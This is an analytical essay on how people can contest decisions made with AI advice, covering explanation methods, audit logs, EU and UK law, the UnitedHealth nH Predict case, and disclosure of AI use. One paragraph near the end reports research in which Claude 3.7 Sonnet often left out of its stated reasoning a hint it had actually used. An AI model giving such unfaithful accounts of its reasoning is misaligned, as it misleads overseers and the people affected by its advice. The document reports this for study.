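One kind of explanation, the counterfactual, states what change in the data would have changed the result. The housing applicant might learn that she would have had priority if her income had been €50 a month lower. That seems arbitrary, and she might argue that she and someone earning €50 less should get the same answer. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that even if she is right, she has shown only that the tool misjudges one of the two, and it may be the other person who should have been refused. The paper proves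 similar results for two other popular methods. LIME estimates whether each factor pushes the result up or down in similar cases, and Anchors looks for facts that nearly always lead to the same result. Both can expose an error among cases like hers without showing that her own result was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that the tool used wrong data about her and would have given a different answer with the right data. To find out, she needs to see the data and try the tool with corrected values. Another is relevant evidence that the tool never considered, such as her medical letter. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real tools are not ideal, and few can process an unexpected letter, so she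 would have to persuade a person that the letter matters.

The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the office trained 100 versions of its tool that were equally accurate overall, and 70 rated her "low" while 30 gave her priority. If she deserves priority, 70 versions are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues tested show that this is a realistic worry. But the minimum chance of error is always the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50%. An even split is therefore a strong reason for an officer to examine the file, but it cannot show that the refusal was more likely wrong than right.

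Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, under which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can sometimes do that. For example, a rejected job applicant has strong grounds for complaint if he learns that he would have had an interview had he been white.

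Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so a person may not be given the one that matters. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that another year's experience would have been enough, and leave out that being of a different race would also have been enough. Testing every combination of characteristics that should not matter soon becomes unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. For plain data errors, they recommend showing people their record and asking whether it is right, which takes much less work.

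### Explaining what the officer did

Huang and Grote mostly assume that a machine decides alone. They note that when a person decides with a machine's advice, the affected person also has to understand how the decision-maker used the recommendation. An officer can make a bad decision by misunderstanding a good score, or make up for a bad score through careful judgment. An explanation of the tool alone would not show whether either had happened.

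In a useful explanation, the office might tell the housing applicant that the tool does not process medical letters, and that the officer read hers but gave it little weight because it was two years old. She could then reply that her condition is permanent, or send a new letter. If the office writes only that it "considered all the circumstances", she has nothing specific to answer.

The explanation also has to be true. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish explanations that are faithful to how a system worked from those that merely sound plausible. They describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model sorts legal cases and then gives reasons that may be no more than plausible. An officer can likewise follow the score and then search the file for reasons to put in the letter. The applicant could refute every stated reason and still be refused, because the decision was based on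 the score.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Houston's school district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas agreed, but said that protecting trade secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. If the district could not use the scores fairly without revealing SAS's secrets, it had to give up the policy and let SAS keep them. This puts the burden on the public body, which chose the supplier and could have negotiated access before signing the contract.

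The other common objection is that people who know how a tool works will manipulate it. Huang and Grote add that better-off people are best placed to do so, which could increase inequality. How serious this is depends on what the authority reveals. A list of the exact signals that trigger a fraud investigation would help fraudsters, but telling an applicant that the office has recorded her income as €2,400 gives her little to exploit. If she learns that medical evidence counts and sends a genuine letter, she is giving the office a fact it needed, not manipulating the tool.

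Partial disclosure would therefore meet most of her needs. She could have her score, her data, a list of relevant factors the tool ignores, and perhaps a few trial runs with corrected values. Limiting the trial runs would also reduce the risk that someone queries the model enough to reconstruct it or infer other people's private data.

If the applicant has to challenge the model itself, the court or an independent expert could inspect it in confidence, much as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling provides. But a judge who inspects a model alone may not know what to look for. The Wisconsin judges could not get basic questions answered, and in Houston an expert with privileged access still could not reproduce the scores. Private inspection also cannot catch errors that only the applicant would recognize, such as an income on file that belongs to someone else, so she needs to see her own data even if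 an expert examines everything else.

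## Records that show what the advice did

If the housing office gives the applicant her score, she learns what advice the officer received but not what the officer did with it. She needs an audit trail to find that out. An audit trail stores the inputs, system version, advice, human actions and reasons needed to reconstruct the decision. The most useful entries are those software recorded at the time, before anyone knew she would object.

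### What an audit trail should contain

The applicant might allege that the tool had the wrong facts, that the officer barely looked at the case, that the officer overlooked important evidence, or that the score changed the result. Different entries support or defeat each allegation.

| Entry | Helps the applicant if | Helps the office if |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The tool used a wrong income or never received the medical letter | The tool had the right facts |
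| System version | That version had a known fault, or nobody had tested it | It had passed relevant tests |
| Advice as displayed | The officer saw a bare "low priority" | The screen warned that the tool ignores attachments |
| Other documents opened | The officer never opened the letter | The officer opened it before deciding |
| Time spent | The officer could not have read everything in that time | The officer had time to read the file |
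| View recorded before the advice | The officer leaned towards priority, then refused | The officer already meant to refuse |
| Changes made | The officer signed the software's draft untouched | The officer corrected a fact or rewrote a reason |
| Reasons | They repeat the tool's factors and omit the rest of the file | They explain how much weight the letter deserved |

An office that stores only the score may lose part of the advice. The database might contain the number 31, while the officer saw a red label and a form with "refuse" already selected.

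The most direct evidence that advice influenced a decision is a view the officer recorded before seeing the advice. If writing it takes a minute, an office with 2,000 applications a year would spend only about 33 hours on it. The office could instead ask for it in a random tenth of cases, which would show roughly how often the score changes officers' minds, but most applicants would then have no such entry in their files. Officers who know that a score is coming may also write the first view carelessly.

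### The log of the four minutes

Suppose the office's software recorded this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9:41:10 | Officer opens the file; version 4.2 of the tool displays "low priority" |
| 9:41:30 | Officer opens the application form |
| 9:43:50 | Officer closes the form and opens a refusal letter that the software has filled with the tool's three main factors |
| 9:45:10 | Officer signs without changing the text |

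The stored inputs match the applicant's form, so she cannot complain that the tool had the wrong income. The officer also kept the form open for over two minutes, which makes it harder to argue that nobody looked at her case.

Her best point is that the medical letter was in the file but does not appear in the log. This supports a claim that the officer failed to consider relevant evidence and weakens the office's argument that a human was meaningfully involved. The office might answer that the officer had read the letter on paper or on an earlier day. It can search the log for an earlier entry, but if there is none, it will need other proof.

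The unchanged refusal letter is weaker evidence, since offices have good cause to use standard wording. But all three reasons for the refusal came from a tool that had no medical information.

The log does not show what the officer would have decided without the score, because the score appeared as soon as the file opened. If the software had required the officer to enter a provisional view before seeing the score, and the officer had written "medical need, probably priority", the score would be the most likely explanation for the refusal.

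### Duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 19, the provider, the company that supplies the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, in this case the housing office (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, although other law, especially data protection law, may set a different period. The provider must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*.

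These logs may contain very little about the officer. Article 12 is mainly about detecting risks and monitoring how the system works. It specifies the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A housing tool could comply without recording which documents the officer opened, particularly if they were in separate case management software.

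Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Organisations often offer an org chart as proof, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, when they should intervene and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

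All these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and later or not at all for some older systems. Six months is also a short time to keep a log. An applicant refused in January who learns about the score in September may find that the office has lawfully deleted the log. In England she would usually be too late for judicial review by then, but she would have six years to bring many contract or data protection claims. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so an office should not keep every log forever. It could reasonably keep logs until the main time limits have passed, and it should stop any deletion as soon as someone complains.

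The UK has no equivalent logging rule for ordinary AI-assisted decisions. The ICO's draft guidance advises organisations to record what the human reviewer did, but sets no retention period. But section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires police forces to log when someone consults personal data in an automated system and, as far as possible, who it was. A housing office could similarly log who consulted a medical letter and when.

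### Getting the records

The cheapest way to start is an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR, which applies to banks as well as public bodies. The applicant can ask for the inputs, the score and any notes about her, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, and a housing officer's remarks about an applicant's need seem similar. But the Court held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, so a housing office might withhold a passage about how to interpret its rules.

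The Court considered access logs in 2023. A man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court held that he was entitled to know when and why employees had consulted it. He could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and only after the bank had taken those employees' rights into account. UK courts can consider this ruling but do not have to follow it.

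Freedom of information laws are better for records about the office's general practice. In the UK, the applicant could ask a council for its instructions to staff, its tests of the tool, its contract with the supplier and figures on how often staff override the tool. The council normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £450, or if disclosure would harm the supplier's commercial interests and the public interest favours secrecy. These laws generally do not cover private companies.

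In a judicial review in England, the authority has a duty of candour, so it must explain fully and accurately how it made the decision, even where the facts hurt its case. The two sides do not automatically exchange all relevant documents, but the court can order the authority to produce particular documents if they are necessary to decide the case fairly. In a case about phones that officials had taken from migrants, the Home Office at first denied having a blanket policy of seizing them, and in 2022 the High Court found that it had breached its duty of candour. A claimant therefore has good reason to ask for the log as well as the authority's account.

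In an ordinary civil lawsuit, each side can usually force the other to hand over relevant documents. This process, called discovery, is particularly broad in American courts, where a party can demand any relevant information that is not legally privileged, as long as the demand is proportionate to the case.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

An American lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows what discovery can produce. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. Lokken and the other patients had private insurance plans under Medicare, the public health programme mainly for older Americans.

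The case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to dismiss staff who did not follow them.

UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on sworn statements, describes two groups of staff at the company's subsidiary naviHealth. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Only the physicians, about 122 of them, may deny it, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a patient still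 qualifies for care.

No court has decided which account is true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. Two contract claims survived because the insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. At that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

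One of those allegations is widely known as a "90% error rate". According to Potter, the complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. This shows very little about the other 99,800 denials, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Potter adds that, across all such insurers in 2023, appeals overturned more than 80% of the challenged refusals to authorise care in advance, so a high reversal rate is not unique to nH Predict.

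UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with the narrow question of whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then settled much of what the company had to hand over:

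| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Claims | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Records about facilities where it does not use the tool |
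| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who recommend care; names of those involved in 300 patients' cases | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records of its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and of government investigations into AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |

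Not getting the source code hurts the plaintiffs less than one might expect, because they need to prove who made the decisions. Staff records might show that, but the code would not. Potter cites a report by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the evaluations and disciplinary files confirm this, UnitedHealth will struggle to present the tool as just a planning aid. A patient who claimed that the estimate itself was wrong would have much more use for the data and the code.

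The court allowed documents from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. It cited a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. But naviHealth's staff started managing the care at the same time, so the increase does not show how much the tool contributed.

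The tool could also affect a denial by a physician who had not seen the estimate. If a coordinator schedules a review for the day on which nH Predict expects the patient to leave, the physician may consider ending coverage sooner than they otherwise would. A log of the physician's actions would not show this effect. To detect it, the plaintiffs would need the estimates, review dates and denials for many patients. Denials clustered around the estimated dates would suggest that the tool influenced their timing, but the physicians could still have judged each case independently on the day.

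The plaintiffs may not have to prove that the tool changed every denial. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) sets out their argument that members overpaid for plans that promised decisions by people. In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

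Discovery has been slow. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, reported a 30-day extension for producing tens of thousands of documents, and UnitedHealth later asked for more time. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members and puts the trial-ready date around 6 December 2027, four years after the complaint. Those dates may have moved, because in September the court postponed an expert deadline and asked both sides to propose further extensions (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

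### A right to test the system

Few refused applicants can afford a lawsuit of that length. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving people evidence before they go to court. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a copy of the system. She could then vary her data up to 50 times and see how the score changed, without seeing the code. The organisation would have to provide the version that made the original decision.

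In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, but her rejection would not be automatically reversed. A smaller change in score could also be grounds for an appeal, for instance if it moved her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking.

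The right would apply even if the score only advised a person. Stewart argues that if the score influenced that person, the organisation must explain why it reacted to the change, and if the score had no influence, one may ask why the organisation uses the system at all. The second half of this argument is weak, because a housing office could use scores to choose which files to open first and ignore the scores when deciding each case. Testing the tool would show how the advice depends on the applicant's data, but she would still need the officer's log to find out how the advice affected the decision.

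Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. In the disputes that had ended, claimants with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access wins cases. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and a strong claim may persuade a judge to order disclosure. The coding is another problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with good cases are more likely to manage. One person did all the coding, and another table in the paper shows 13 failed or successful cases without access instead of 11. But the argument for access does not depend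 on these success rates, because a person who cannot check her data has no fair chance to show that it is wrong, whether or not she would have won.

### When the records mislead

Timestamps help a little in identifying reasons that an officer wrote afterwards to fit the score. If the officer wrote about the medical letter only after the applicant complained, a court should give that explanation less weight than a note from the day of the decision. But an officer who has seen the score can also write a misleading note that day, which is another reason for officers to record their view before they see the advice.

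Language models make the record harder to interpret. The same model can give different answers to the same question, because its choice of words is usually partly random, and the supplier may replace the model between the decision and the challenge. The office therefore cannot rely on running the model again later and has to store the exact prompt, documents, model version, settings and answer.

This variation also affects Stewart's proposal. Suppose a model recommends refusing the housing applicant in 70% of runs on her unchanged file. If she adds the medical evidence and gets one recommendation to grant priority, that result is weak evidence that the addition changed the advice. If she splits her 50 tests equally between the two versions of the file, only a difference in refusal rates of about 25 percentage points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

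In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when they slipped hints into test questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its stated reasoning in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. Newer models may behave differently, but an office should not assume that the stored reasoning is complete. The stored reasoning is good evidence of what the officer read, and so of what may have persuaded the officer, but repeated tests with changed facts are better evidence of why the model recommended refusal.

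Detailed logs also let managers monitor staff. An officer who knows that managers check reading times can leave a document open without reading it, to make the review look careful in the log. Managers could also use the records to find and discipline people who depart from the advice too often, much as the plaintiffs say naviHealth did. Officers would then have a reason to follow the score even when they disagreed with it. An office can reduce this risk by recording documents and decisions but not every keystroke, and by using individual logs only for disputes and quality checks, not for targets.

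The applicant is usually challenging the same organisation that keeps the records. That organisation decides what to log and may lose or alter the entries. Keeping copies with an independent body would make alterations easier to detect, but would not help with events that nobody recorded. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if a party destroyed it to keep the other side from using it. Stewart would shift the burden to the organisation whenever required records were missing. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came close to this when Uber could not show what its reviewers had done. For a housing office with a clear duty to keep logs, Stewart's rule is fairer than the American one, because an applicant can hardly prove why the office's records disappeared.

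## Whether people should be told that AI advice was used

The housing applicant can get the score, the log and the office's test results only if she thinks to ask for them, and nothing in her refusal letter gives her a reason to. French and Canadian rules would require a public body to tell her that AI advice was used. In many other places the office doesn't have to tell her, and people disagree about whether the law should require it.

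### The argument for a duty

Even if she knows nothing about the score, she can argue that her health entitles her to priority, which may be enough in an appeal on the merits. But she cannot complain that the tool skipped her medical letter or that the officer treated "low priority" as final. In *AI and automation*, written for the legal charity Public Law Project, Leslie (2024) describes British lawyers whose clients had received unfair decisions but could not find out what part automation had played. Leslie's *Automated state decision-making* offers barristers techniques for working out whether a tool affected a client's case, but an applicant without a lawyer is unlikely to manage this.

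The British government's answer is that people can already find out whether AI advice was used. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript of oral evidence, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan responds to a question about redress by pointing to the courts, the data protection regulator and subject access requests. But a subject access request helps only someone who already suspects that AI was involved. Freedom of information requests are often refused under the exemption for law enforcement, Leslie reports, without the authority considering whether disclosure would cause harm. Open Rights Group's *New report* (October 2026) alleges that immigration officials routinely cite national security. Both organisations campaign for more openness, and their evidence comes from people who had trouble getting answers, so it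 does not show how often authorities reply properly.

Officials have little reason to volunteer that they used AI advice. Disclosure leads to questions that take up staff time, and it may reduce goodwill toward the office. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, and less again if a third party reveals it. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 points on some scale and exposure lowers it by 24. Silence then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 16/24, or two-thirds. The chance is probably much lower for an office whose letters never mention its tool.

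British public bodies behaved much as this reasoning predicts when they had a choice. In 2021 the government introduced a standard form on which they could publish details of their algorithmic tools. By March 2024 they had published seven records, and only eight of 32 organisations in a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied, as Computer Weekly reported. The Public Law Project's own register listed 55 tools at about that time. The organisation had compiled the list from the work of journalists, academics and campaigners, according to its *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make government AI transparent*.

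Not telling people that a tool was used also hides repeated errors. Suppose 300 people a year send the housing office medical letters that the tool ignores, and 15 of those refused go to a law centre. Each of the centre's five advisers sees about three of them, and every case looks like one officer's poor judgment. If the refusal letters mentioned the tool, the centre could find all 15 cases by searching its files. Settlements make such patterns even harder to see. Leslie notes that many clients get their own problem resolved before a case reaches court, which leaves a possibly unlawful system running. The housing office could settle all 15 cases and keep using a tool that ignores everyone else's medical letters.

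### Lower trust in sound decisions

One objection to requiring offices to disclose AI use is that people will lose trust in sound decisions. The experiments that explain why offices don't disclose it also support this objection. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants in total. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording did not prevent the loss, nor did adding that a human had reviewed the AI's output. It also made no difference whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary.

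A 16% fall in trust does not mean that 16% of the students stopped trusting the professor. The experiments also concerned generative AI doing work that people expected a person to do, and Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that such use is less legitimate. People might react less strongly to a housing officer consulting a score, or more strongly because more is at stake. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a manager's for hiring and evaluating staff, but not for scheduling work. However, the experiment compared decisions made by an algorithm and by a person, rather than decisions made by people with and without AI advice.

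The amount of detail in a notice may also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) tested how 40 readers responded to notices about AI use in news articles. Their trust fell after a detailed notice but not after a one-line notice, although many said they wanted the detail. On that evidence, an office worried about losing trust should keep its notices short.

Refusal letters may work differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on courts and police, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them clearly. The two findings are compatible, because a newspaper that describes its use of AI is explaining its production methods, which readers may find off-putting, while an office that explains a refusal answers a question the applicant already has. Nobody seems to have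 tested whether good reasons in a refusal letter make up for the trust lost by mentioning AI.

Even if disclosure always reduced trust, secrecy would be a poor way to preserve it, because it protects trust in bad decisions as well as good ones, and the applicant cannot tell which kind she has received. An office with a sound tool has better options, such as publishing the tool's test results. The loss of trust may also shrink as AI becomes more familiar, though University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* calls this unclear, and participants who frequently used AI lost as much trust as the rest.

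### Notices that nobody reads

Critics of mandatory disclosure have plenty of evidence that people ignore standard notices. In a study published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment for access, and 98% of the students did not notice this clause.

People are more likely to notice the disclosure in a refusal letter, because they have just been refused something and want to know why. That advantage would disappear if every office added "we may use automated tools to support our decisions" to every letter. The sentence would be accurate almost everywhere, but an applicant would learn nothing from it about her own case. The housing office could instead write: "A computer tool rated your application 'low priority'. It does not read medical letters. You can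 ask us for a copy of its output." This takes no longer to read than many standard footers, and from it she would know to check whether her medical evidence was missed and that she can request the output.

The notice can be useful even if not every applicant reads it. In the law centre example, it is enough for one adviser to read it.

### Weak appeals and gaming

Some people would appeal just because they dislike computers. This would cost staff time, but a fall in the success rate of appeals would not show that the notice had failed. Take an office that refuses 1,200 people a year, 120 of them wrongly, and assume that its reviewers always reach the right answer:

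| | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews requested by people wrongly refused | 30 | 55 |
| Reviews requested by people correctly refused | 30 | 75 |
| Success rate | 50% | 42% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 90 | 65 |

The success rate drops because the notice attracts more weak requests than strong ones, but it also leads to 25 more corrected refusals. At two hours per review, the 70 extra reviews take 140 hours, or just under six hours for each additional person who gets the right decision. Most people would probably consider that a reasonable amount of time for a housing decision, though perhaps not for a parking permit.

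These figures are invented. No published trial appears to have compared appeal rates after letters with and without an AI notice. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that hardly any patients appealed although most appeals succeeded, which would suggest that too few appeals can be a bigger problem than too many. An office could test the effect of a notice by adding it to a random half of its refusals for a few months and comparing the number of reviews and how many succeed.

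The risk that people will game a tool is a weak objection to a notice that reveals little more than the tool's existence. For fuller disclosures, the UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* already exempts information that would allow gaming, hinder law enforcement or damage someone's commercial interests. Experience with freedom of information suggests that someone independent should check how often authorities use these exemptions.

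### Human advice goes undisclosed too

An office does not normally tell an applicant that her case officer asked a colleague's opinion, and an opponent of disclosure can ask why software should be different. Narayan made a similar point about legal responsibility in general when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing laws apply to AI in the same way as to older statistical methods such as linear regression.

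In the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts, people showed no sign of deferring more to machines than to human experts, which supports part of this objection. A duty to disclose AI advice therefore has to rest on other differences. An applicant can guess that officers talk to each other, but she has no reason to suspect that a program has ranked her against thousands of strangers. A colleague's bad advice usually harms one person, while a fault in the tool affects everyone it scores. Human advice is also less secret than the objection implies, since fairness often requires a public body to disclose the substance of adverse advice, whoever gave it.

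Narayan's comparison is a good argument for a disclosure duty that applies whatever the technology. A points formula in a spreadsheet can be as wrong as a neural network and as well hidden, and the French rule covers both.

### Where the duty would begin

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions such as hiring and discipline. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

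The worry about innocuous tools is justified. A housing officer might use AI to correct spelling, find a regulation, transcribe a phone call and summarise a file. If the office had to disclose all of these uses, every letter would carry a notice and people would learn nothing from it. A workable duty to disclose therefore needs a materiality threshold, a minimum level of importance below which the office need not mention that it used AI.

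Whether a use of AI is important enough to disclose can depend on the decision or on the AI's part in it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) focuses on the decision, announcing a recommendation that organisations state when and how they use AI systems that can have significant impacts on people. This threshold would exempt a tool that books meeting rooms, but it would cover a spell-checker in a housing office if "systems" meant any software involved in the decision.

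The alternative is to ask how much the AI influenced the result, as Huq does when he ties the duty to inquire to AI that "materially influences" a decision. A court can apply that test after hearing evidence about one disputed case, but an office that sends out letters every day would struggle to do so. An office cannot tell from its override rate how many refusals its tool caused, as the earlier comparison of two hypothetical housing offices shows. Asking each officer whether the score mattered would be even less reliable, since officers could avoid the work of sending a notice by answering "no".

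A better test is whether the software produced something about this particular person that the decision-maker saw before deciding. Scores, rankings, fraud flags and draft refusals meet this test, but a spell-checker or a search for the relevant regulation does not. Summaries also meet it, and they can do a lot of damage even though they recommend nothing. If a language model condenses a 40-page file to one page and leaves out the medical letter, an officer who would have given the letter great weight may never learn that it exists. Machine translation of the letter would also count, and should, because a mistranslated diagnosis could lead to the applicant losing her flat. Combined with the committee's limit to significant effects, this test would exclude most ordinary office software.

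### Who should judge materiality

New York City lets employers judge for themselves whether their hiring tools meet the threshold for disclosure. Since 2023, they have had to publish bias audits and give notice if they use certain automated tools, but only where a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool falls below the threshold does not have to tell anyone.

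Legislators could avoid this by listing the uses that always count, as the EU did in Annex III of its AI Act, although a list becomes outdated. Public Law Project (2023) argued for compulsory transparency overseen by an independent regulator, either the Information Commissioner's Office or a new body for AI. The two approaches work well together. The list would settle the common cases. For anything else, an office would decide once for each tool whether to notify people, write down why, and send any decision not to notify them to the regulator, which could overrule it. Individual officers would then not have to make the judgment, and an outsider could at least count the exemptions.

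Ministers have not said whether they want such a duty. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Narayan whether organisations must meet conditions such as disclosure before deploying AI, he replied that he did "not have a single answer across the whole range of regimes". In September 2026 the committee recommended a duty to give people a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what the AI is being used for (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government's response was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained about the delay.

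### Four designs and what they cost

A duty to tell people that AI advice was used could take several forms. The hours below are rough assumptions for the office with 1,200 refusals a year, where one in ten people refused asks for more information.

| Design | Likely cost | What it enables | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Two or three days for each tool, plus updates | Researchers, journalists and lawyers can look for faulty tools | Whether the office used the tool in her case |
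| Line in the decision letter | One change to the template, plus some phone calls | She knows there is advice to ask about; advisers can group similar cases | What the advice was, unless the line states it |
| Explanation on request | 120 hours at an hour each | She can answer the reasons and the officer's use of the score | Anyone who does not ask |
| Release of the advice itself | 30 hours at 15 minutes each, if the office stored it | She can check the facts and compare the advice with the officer's reasons | Why the officer agreed with it |

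The UK's register shows the effects and limits of making reporting compulsory. It had seven records in early 2024, before the government made the standard a requirement for central departments. In early 2025 it still had only 33, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that too few departments were reporting, according to The Stack's *UK gov’s AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The government then promised to publish records for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and did so by the end of the year. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in spring 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later counted 136, from 73 public bodies.

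This is real progress, but the departments themselves identified the tools, so a full set of records does not prove the list was complete. The promise also left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies that carry out much of government's work, even though the requirement extends to some of them. The requirement is government policy rather than law. English councils are only encouraged to take part, so the housing applicant's council can publish nothing without breaking the law.

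Some algorithmic transparency records will never help anyone contest a decision. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) includes among its examples a tool for the Warm Home Discount, which takes money off energy bills, and the supercomputer behind the national weather forecast. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* describes the public research behind the register, in which most people said they would not read it but wanted specialists to do so for them. Specialists need records they can find and understand. Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but a year later ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find and uninformative.

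The Public Law Project wants to connect the register to individual cases. It recommends a statutory duty to publish records. Its *Around the world in AI regulation* also recommends telling people when automation plays a part in decisions that affect them. Its *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) adds that public bodies should link to the register wherever people encounter a tool, so that they learn about it before the decision and not only afterwards. Early notice also lets people adapt their applications, which a line in the refusal letter cannot do. If the housing application form warned that the tool does not read attachments, the applicant could describe her condition on the form itself and might never need to appeal.

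*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asks the EU for guidelines under which organisations using high-risk AI would send explanations without being asked whenever an automated decision has significant effects. BEUC's main argument is that "a right to complain without actionable information is not effective". Under BEUC's proposal, an organisation that thought it owed no explanation would have to give reasons for refusing within a short deadline. Someone who discovered a possible breach could then complain to a market surveillance authority.

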